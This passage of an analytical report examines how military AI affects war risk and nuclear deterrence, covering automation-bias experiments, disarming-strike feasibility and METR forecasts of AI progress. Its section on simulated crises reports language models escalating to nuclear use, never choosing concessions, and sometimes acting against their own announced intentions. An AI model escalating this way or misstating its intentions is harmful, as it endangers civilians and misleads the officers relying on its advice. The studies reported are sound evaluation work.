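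In the bargaining example, the worst case is that both sides overtrust their AI, because each then overestimates its own chances of winning. This is a realistic worry for the United States and China, which are adopting similar tools at the same time. A military that has lost trust in its AI will estimate its chances more modestly, unless it also dismisses its opponent's AI.

### Whether better intelligence would help

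Kreps argues that AI could eventually reduce misjudgement. She has in mind AGI, which she expects in 15 to 30 years, and imagines governments using it to forecast rather than to choose targets. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, a government could simulate the economic damage to itself and how its rival's leaders would probably interpret the move. If rival governments used similar simulations, their expectations would become more alike. They would not have to agree completely to reach a deal. In the example, a deal would be possible if the more confident state lowered its estimate from 70 to 55 per cent, so that the two estimates added up to 1.15.

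She concludes that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that fast, fairly open development may be safer than slow, secret development. Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous. AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks, which he attributes partly to competition.

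Kreps's argument depends on openness, and she admits that a state may lose out if it reveals its progress and a rival does not. She proposes partial steps, such as publishing test results and tracking the computing power and electricity that developers use. Better information could also make war more likely. Pruet and colleagues warn that it can encourage "adventurism" if it convinces leaders that an attack would succeed. AI would probably help more with judging how a rival would react than with judging its forces, because simulations cannot supply facts that the rival has hidden. The RAND researchers expect AI to make hiding easier.

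### Less time to decide

Speed can cause a war even between states that judge each other's strength correctly. It could happen in four steps:

1. One side's software cuts the time it takes to find and strike a missile launcher from hours to minutes, as Maven did for US forces in Iran.
2. The other side fears that its launchers would not survive the start of a war. When a crisis begins, it sends them out onto the roads and tells their crews to fire if they lose contact with headquarters.
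3. The first side detects the movement, which looks the same as preparation for an attack.
4. Its software lists the launchers that are now exposed, and its officers have only minutes to strike before the launchers disappear again.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) would call this inadvertent escalation, because neither side expected its own actions to have this effect. Its paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) distinguishes this from deliberate escalation and from accidents. The paper also warns that decision-makers can be biased towards acting when they cannot see the reasoning behind a recommendation. One likely reason is that targeting software lists things to attack and ways to attack them, but does not list waiting as an option. An officer who wants to wait therefore has to argue against a recommendation without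 knowing how the software reached it. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on quick intuition than on careful thought.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and the staff need eight to confirm the launch, which leaves four minutes for a decision. Software that confirms the launch in two minutes would leave ten. Horowitz thinks this could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. But leaders would again have only four minutes if the opponent built missiles that arrived in six.

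The effect of faster decisions depends mostly on how armed forces use the time AI saves. They have good reason to use it for checking in a warning centre, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but to strike before the enemy moves in a conventional battle. AI may therefore give national leaders more time to assess an attack but leave commanders at the front less time to avoid starting one.

### Whether officers follow the software

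Few researchers have tested soldiers for automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten pictures of aircraft. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Usually an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

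With the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the other group in 9 per cent. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the others. The cadets were also more likely to change their answer when told that their adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still going on (4.6 per cent).

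Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials matches the total number of easy pictures with AI advice and so seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Distrust can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified it as civilian.

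The results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but the cadets had an easier task than officers in a war. They decided for themselves before they received any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven starts with the software's label. They also did not have to work through hundreds of targets on a commander's deadline. The experiment could not measure how often people miss a problem because the software fails to warn them, an error that seems to have occurred before the strike on the school in Minab. Training would not help much if commanders told their staff to approve recommendations without checking them.

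### Language models in simulated crises

Some targeting systems now include language models, so researchers have tested how such models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 329 turns across 21 games.

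In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes turned a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one by "accident", and only the model whose action had changed knew it was not deliberate.

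At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the opponent. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a time limit, usually because it showed restraint, but won six of the eight that had one. Its opponents sometimes misread it badly. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the 11th of 12 turns and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

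The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so the rules made conceding a losing strategy. The score did not count civilian deaths. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The deadlines also varied with the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

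The models were much less aggressive in a test that had no score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country faced the decision. Each model answered every question five times, with the possible answers in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

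Part of the difference between the two studies comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 32 decisions by the two players. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 46 per cent of games would include it. The scoring rules and the pressure of the stories probably account for much of the remaining gap to 95 per cent.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a staff officer who asked such a model once could not be sure of getting the same advice again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese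 than in English, the only language Payne had used.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models are poor substitutes for particular leaders. It compared how 214 national security experts played a war game about a US-China crisis with how language models simulated the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their behavior.

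None of these figures is an estimate of how likely a real crisis is to end in war. Real leaders would be risking their lives and their countries, and leaders since 1945 have shown far more restraint than the models in Payne's games. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that 80 years may be too short to show how strong that restraint is. Simulations are more useful for comparing versions of the same crisis, for instance with and without a deadline, and for checking what advice a model would give an officer. All the models in these tests are at least a generation old, so armed forces would have to repeat such checks on the models they use.

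### Losing a drone and losing a crew

War games with people can also test whether uncrewed weapons make a crisis more or less dangerous. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident. A fictional country had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that its crew of four had died.

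The teams that had lost a drone generally favoured a milder response. Lin-Greenberg argues that this is because losing a machine is a smaller loss and causes less anger than losing people. Seven games are too few for statistical tests, but he also checked the result with a survey experiment.

A few real incidents fit this finding. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a crewed Russian plane. Russia did not respond to the first loss but launched retaliatory air strikes after the second, according to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part I*. Losing two aircraft in a month may have added to Russia's anger, though. When Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in 2019, the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. But the loss of a crew does not always lead to fighting. After North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans,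 the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

Drones may still raise the overall risk of war, because governments use them more freely than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones limit escalation but make the use of force more frequent. Suppose a shootdown has a 4 per cent chance of leading to war if the aircraft has a crew and a 1 per cent chance if it does not. If states replaced crewed aircraft with drones and shootdowns became five times as common, the total risk would rise by a quarter.

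The results also may not apply to other countries or larger losses. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) pointed out that Chinese or Russian officers might react differently from the Americans in the games. A state with few drones might not tolerate losing many of them. The games tested only how people respond to losing a drone, but a drone attack that kills people could provoke as much anger as any other attack.

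If a drone that chooses its own targets attacks by mistake, the victim cannot tell whether somebody ordered the attack. Horowitz suggests that states share information about their autonomous systems and discuss incidents under an agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such talks could help, but a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it a malfunction. Rivals would be more likely to believe a government's honest explanation if it had a record of reporting its own accidents before the crisis.

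## Whether nuclear deterrence survives AI

In a war between nuclear powers, the side that loses the conventional fighting can still destroy the other side's cities if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as China, Russia and the United States all have this capability, none of them can safely press a conventional advantage very far against the others. The threat of nuclear retaliation also accounts for most of the expected damage that makes preventive war irrational in the bargaining model. If AI took second-strike capability away from one of these countries, a rival's lead in drones or targeting software would matter much more.

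In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not give a country much power to conquer such a state.

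Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than they protect disputed territory. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize land that its opponent would not fight a nuclear war to keep, and could help China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But AI would give its owner far more power if it undermined nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading state might then be able to threaten and dominate its rivals with no serious check.

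### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

A disarming strike would destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it could use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s. A longer paper by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that the strike would be easier in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, leaving only a few submarines hidden at sea. In a crisis, they would move the launchers onto roads and send more submarines to sea.

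To destroy dispersed launchers, the attacker has to track all of them at once across a country the size of China or Russia. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness. With enough of them, an attacker could scan the roads almost continuously and use AI to pick out the launchers. It would then have to send each launcher's position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moved. Horowitz doubts that all of this would work at the same time against an opponent trying to hide. Tunnels and dummy launchers would make the attack harder, and Pimpale accepts that a defender could add them fairly quickly.

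Submarines are harder to find. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect, and satellites with lasers might find one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow it. Horowitz points out that such drones have little power and cannot easily communicate under water, and that monitoring even the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors.

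A submarine's last known position quickly becomes almost useless to an attacker. At 30 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of that position after ten minutes and within 30 kilometres after an hour. If a nuclear warhead can sink it from 3 kilometres away, the attacker would need at least three warheads to cover the area after ten minutes and at least 100 after an hour. At 100 warheads per submarine, attacking six submarines would use up China's whole arsenal of about 600. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this limit as especially severe for China. Submarines could also patrol where enemy drones cannot follow. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that American submarines could use Lake Superior and Russian ones Lake Baikal.

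If an attack missed a few weapons, the attacker would have to shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors that could do this, and each hits its target 55 per cent of the time. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one got through. Pimpale instead imagines about 100,000 cheap interceptors in orbit. The idea dates from the 1980s, and the United States abandoned it because of the cost but has now revived it in its Golden Dome programme.

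Missile defence matters so much because it lets the attacker make mistakes. Suppose the defender has 100 hidden missiles with one warhead each, and the attacker's shield stops 90 per cent of those that survive the strike:

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one gets through the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Almost 100% | 63% |
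| 99% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

Even with a 99 per cent success rate and a good shield, the attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The table also assumes that failures are independent, but a single software error could leave dozens of missiles intact, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add more missiles, or evade the shield with weapons that manoeuvre in flight or arrive by sea.

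An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Some states plan to launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, but missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten. Cyberattacks could add to the delay. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but that software able to find new flaws could make the system's operators doubt what they see.

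The usual defence is to keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. Fearon recommends doing this more strictly and giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. If they use each code only once, no computer can break the message by calculation. A state can also issue orders in advance, as British prime ministers do in letters that submarine commanders open if the government has been destroyed. An attacker that disabled a command system would gain only some time, and would still have to destroy the weapons in that time.

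Horowitz adds a danger that exists even if no one plans a disarming strike. Some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on headquarters and communications, which both Chinese and American planners expect in a conventional war, could look like the start of a nuclear war.

### Cheaper weapons and cheaper countermeasures

Pimpale's argument is mainly about money. The technology to build large fleets of satellites and interceptors already exists, but they cost too much. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the state that builds missiles wins the arms race. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the state that builds interceptors wins.

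He uses the accounts of two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that such savings are possible. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall by half to two thirds. A $10 million interceptor would still cost over $3 million, and missiles would still be cheaper.

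The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and parts. Pimpale expects some of it there, because a device that detects which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But making 100,000 interceptors would make the design cost of each one very small even without AI, leaving less for AI to save. A tenfold fall in price is possible, but these accounts do not show that it is likely.

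Fearon had made the opposing case nine months earlier. He thinks a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not give a leader a reliable estimate of success. The defender can add to the uncertainty, for example by deploying decoys or by choosing patrol routes with a coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country. Governments have failed to keep out drugs, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. As the one exception, Fearon admits he does not know what a state could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

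Pimpale and Fearon disagree most about who would adapt faster. Pimpale thinks the attacker's better AI would let it overcome each countermeasure before the defender could invent the next, and that the attacker could be ready two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. Fearon has the stronger case, because most of his countermeasures need little new technology and only a few of the defender's weapons have to survive. Pimpale also considers a secret build-up, for example with orbital weapons disguised as data centres. But rivals would notice tens of thousands of new satellites, whatever their stated purpose, and without those satellites the attacker would have no shield.

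Fearon's argument is weaker for a state that has few weapons or reacts slowly. His countermeasures are also dangerous. A government would have trouble keeping control of bombs hidden in foreign cities, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to deter. Accurate weapons might also make leaders more willing to consider an attack. Pimpale cites research suggesting that low-yield warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. A leader who believed this would have one less reason to hold back, though the risk of retaliation would remain.

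### The 1983 false alarm and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's doubt was reasonable because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm once every five years. If the chance of a real attack in any month is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being genuine. A better algorithm could help by raising fewer false alarms, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and an enemy might find ways to deceive it. Horowitz also worries that a government that trusted such a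 system would employ fewer officers like Petrov, or that automation bias would stop those officers from questioning it.

The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation. Accounts of the system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", differ on the details and on whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz gives the most common version:

1. Perimeter detects signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It tries to contact the General Staff, the military high command.
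3. If nobody answers, it passes the authority to launch to local commanders.
4. It fires rockets that broadcast the launch order.

Perimeter had a stabilising effect, because Soviet leaders who were confident that it would retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a false detection combined with a communications failure could have caused a nuclear launch that no leader had ordered. The American system also sent out launch orders automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

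### Why confident states take fewer risks

Horowitz argues that a state's use of AI in its nuclear forces will depend on how sure it is that it can retaliate. A state that trusts its second-strike capability has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may accept a higher risk of accidents in return for speed. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than American ones, so it relies more on nuclear weapons, and it has shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, two former US arms-control officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

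Authoritarian governments may have another motive to automate nuclear launch, because software cannot refuse an order or join a coup. But a weak state has good reason to be careful. If North Korea's software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and fired, the United States would almost certainly destroy the regime. Horowitz presents his claim as a prediction that future evidence will test. That evidence may be hard to get, because the governments most likely to confirm the prediction are also the most secretive.

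Automation may also appeal to governments that want to make nuclear threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it could be more believable if the leader has handed the decision to a machine and can no longer back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and supports this with a survey experiment in Britain. People answering a survey face no real danger, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would respond. It does suggest that some leaders might want such a system even if they trusted their arsenals.

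The United States has so far given AI mainly peripheral roles in its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 experts, who noted that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems. They considered uses such as weapons research less risky, but thought using AI to advise decision-makers could be extremely dangerous. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

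Official US policy, set out in 2022, keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that this policy overlooks "left of launch" operations, in which US forces would predict an enemy's launch and disable the missiles beforehand. Even if a person approved every step, the enemy would still see the operation as an attempt to disarm it.

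### How China and Russia have responded

Chinese researchers were worried about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence well before the latest AI models. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University study, which argued that AI could do harm just by making China's retaliation less credible, even without making a disarming strike possible. The study said that US work on tracking mobile launchers was increasing Chinese and Russian fears, and it suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors. It also warned that such steps could leave governments to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. But it suggested that better intelligence could reassure governments that distrust each other, and that China could strengthen its silos.

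China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to grow from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. In a November 2025 policy paper, the government still promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called its forces "lean and effective", but it listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it was developing. These would let China fire before incoming missiles landed, which would protect its silo-based missiles but leave its leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. AI is probably not the main cause of the build-up, since China has long had reason to fear accurate US missiles and missile defences.

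Russia's best-known response is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, announced by Putin in 2018, that would steer itself across an ocean with a nuclear warhead. Fearon thinks that US missile defences, and the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, helped to persuade Russia to develop weapons of this kind. Poseidon is much slower than a missile, so it would be of little use in a first strike, but Russia could use it to retaliate however good US missile defences became. Horowitz reports doubts about how close it is to deployment. If Russia kept such weapons at sea for years, it would have to trust their software and communications in a way it does not have to trust those of a missile in a silo.

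The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. The main agreement on AI is much weaker. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but it covers only the final decision. A president with eight minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, even if software produced the warning and the list of options. Neither the US nor China can check whether the other complies.

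China has since become vaguer. Its November 2025 paper says that "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, without mentioning nuclear weapons. It has also declined to endorse two international declarations on military AI, one of which calls for human control over nuclear use. Saalman takes the vaguer wording as a sign that China's position could change, though China has not withdrawn its 2024 statement. Russia is not party to that statement, and Horowitz does not include it in his examples of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, which are China, France, Britain and the United States.

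### Why a mistaken fear could still be dangerous

*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) argues that deterrence survives because no attacker can be certain that a disarming strike would destroy every weapon. That uncertainty gives an attacker good reason to hold back, but it does not reassure the defender, which cannot be certain that its weapons would survive. A defender that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of being able to retaliate would still worry about the other 10 per cent. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND study which warned that AI might be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

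Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, because few leaders would consider the gains worth the risk. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how the mere impression that a rival could find a country's nuclear weapons might lead to such a crisis. Nuclear powers would move closer to launching at short notice and would have to take less clear signs of attack seriously.

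In the warning system example, an alarm was 0.6 per cent likely to be real when leaders thought the chance of an attack in a given month was 1 in 10,000. If in a crisis they come to believe that a rival's AI could disarm them, and raise their estimate to 1 in 20, the same alarm will seem 76 per cent likely to be real. If the rival has no such ability and no intention of attacking, the alarm is still almost certainly false, but the leaders are far more likely to launch.

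Fear of a first strike could therefore cause a nuclear war even if AI never made a first strike possible. The danger could begin long before anyone built the satellites and interceptors, since Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times as soon as they believe a rival might succeed. A state that hides its weapons better can wait when an alarm sounds, while one that prepares to launch faster makes each false alarm more dangerous. The United States therefore has an interest in China and Russia hiding their weapons better, but every public advance in tracking submarines or mobile launchers gives them another reason to prepare for a faster launch.

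## How fast AI is advancing, and how well this has been forecast

The danger of a shift in power depends on its size and speed, so most claims about AI and war contain a forecast of AI progress. Pimpale, for example, thinks AI could make a disarming nuclear strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Forecasters most often cite a measurement from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete.

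### What a time horizon is

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The hours are hours of human work, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. The procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

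1. Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for some tasks.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

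The curve has roughly the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An officer who wanted software to check missile warnings would care most about the 99 per cent horizon, but METR does not publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

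In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At the earlier rate, the longest horizon would have grown to about 7 hours in the 20 months between the two reports.

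### New tasks and a new trend

Part of the difference comes from the tests. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The doubling time depends on the tasks, and even more on the year in which the trend line starts:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
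|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November (about 110 days) is much shorter than that of the trend since 2019, but no shorter than METR's January estimates for the trend since 2024.

The old tasks had also become too easy. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and it added harder tasks for its November update. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, not the reported 3.6, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures probably do not belong on a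 single trend line.

### Success on tests and success at work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people it timed were a small, biased sample. A program can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. It adds that its contractors start a task without background knowledge, so they probably need more time than a professional who already knows the code.

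AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, and was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

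In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks (standard tests) are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he thinks the gap is growing.

OpenAI's figures support both Naam and the people he criticises. Drawing a curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, which is not far from METR's rate. But the 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it extends the curves to tasks much shorter than those they are based on. It suggests that agents' ability to complete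 long tasks some of the time has improved much faster than their ability to complete short ones reliably.

Most of the uses of AI in this debate require it to be reliable. Targeting software that is wrong half the time, for example, is worthless unless people check it. But a program that finds a flaw in an enemy network once in ten attempts may still be very valuable, because the attacker can keep trying.

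### Projecting the trend to 2029

The table below projects the 27-hour horizon three years ahead. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The last two rows start at the recent rate, but in one, each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, and in the other, 10 per cent less time.

| Doubling time after November 2026 | Horizon in November 2029 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 950 hours, or half a working year |
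| 3.6 months | About 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 working years |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% longer each time | About 4,200 hours, or two working years |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | No finite answer |

In the last row, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into 36 months. This is impossible, so the formula must fail before then, but we can't tell from the formula when it will.

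None of these figures is a forecast. The first two assume that one past rate will continue, though that rate has already changed once. Growth has also relied on rapidly rising spending on chips, electricity and staff, and a shortage of any of these could slow it. Segal expects further progress to require new breakthroughs and run into unexpected bottlenecks.

Very long horizons may not mean much either. Nobody can time a person on a 14-year task. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that most projects lasting months or years are really many shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If she is right, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to run projects of almost any size, and the difference between 950 hours and 27,600 hours would matter less than it seems. She doubts that this will fully work, because it is difficult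 to divide a long project cleanly.

### Whether AI speeds up its own research

The rate of progress could change most if AI began to do AI research. The strongest evidence that AI is already helping with this research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI's help made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

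The estimate is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Naam suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think more spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

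People's own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's central estimate was that progress on the benchmarks had less than doubled. One reason for the difference is that coding is only part of research. In July, METR (2026) had estimated what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that their total output rose to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its previous level. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and the more productive researchers may also have to wait for computing capacity to run experiments.

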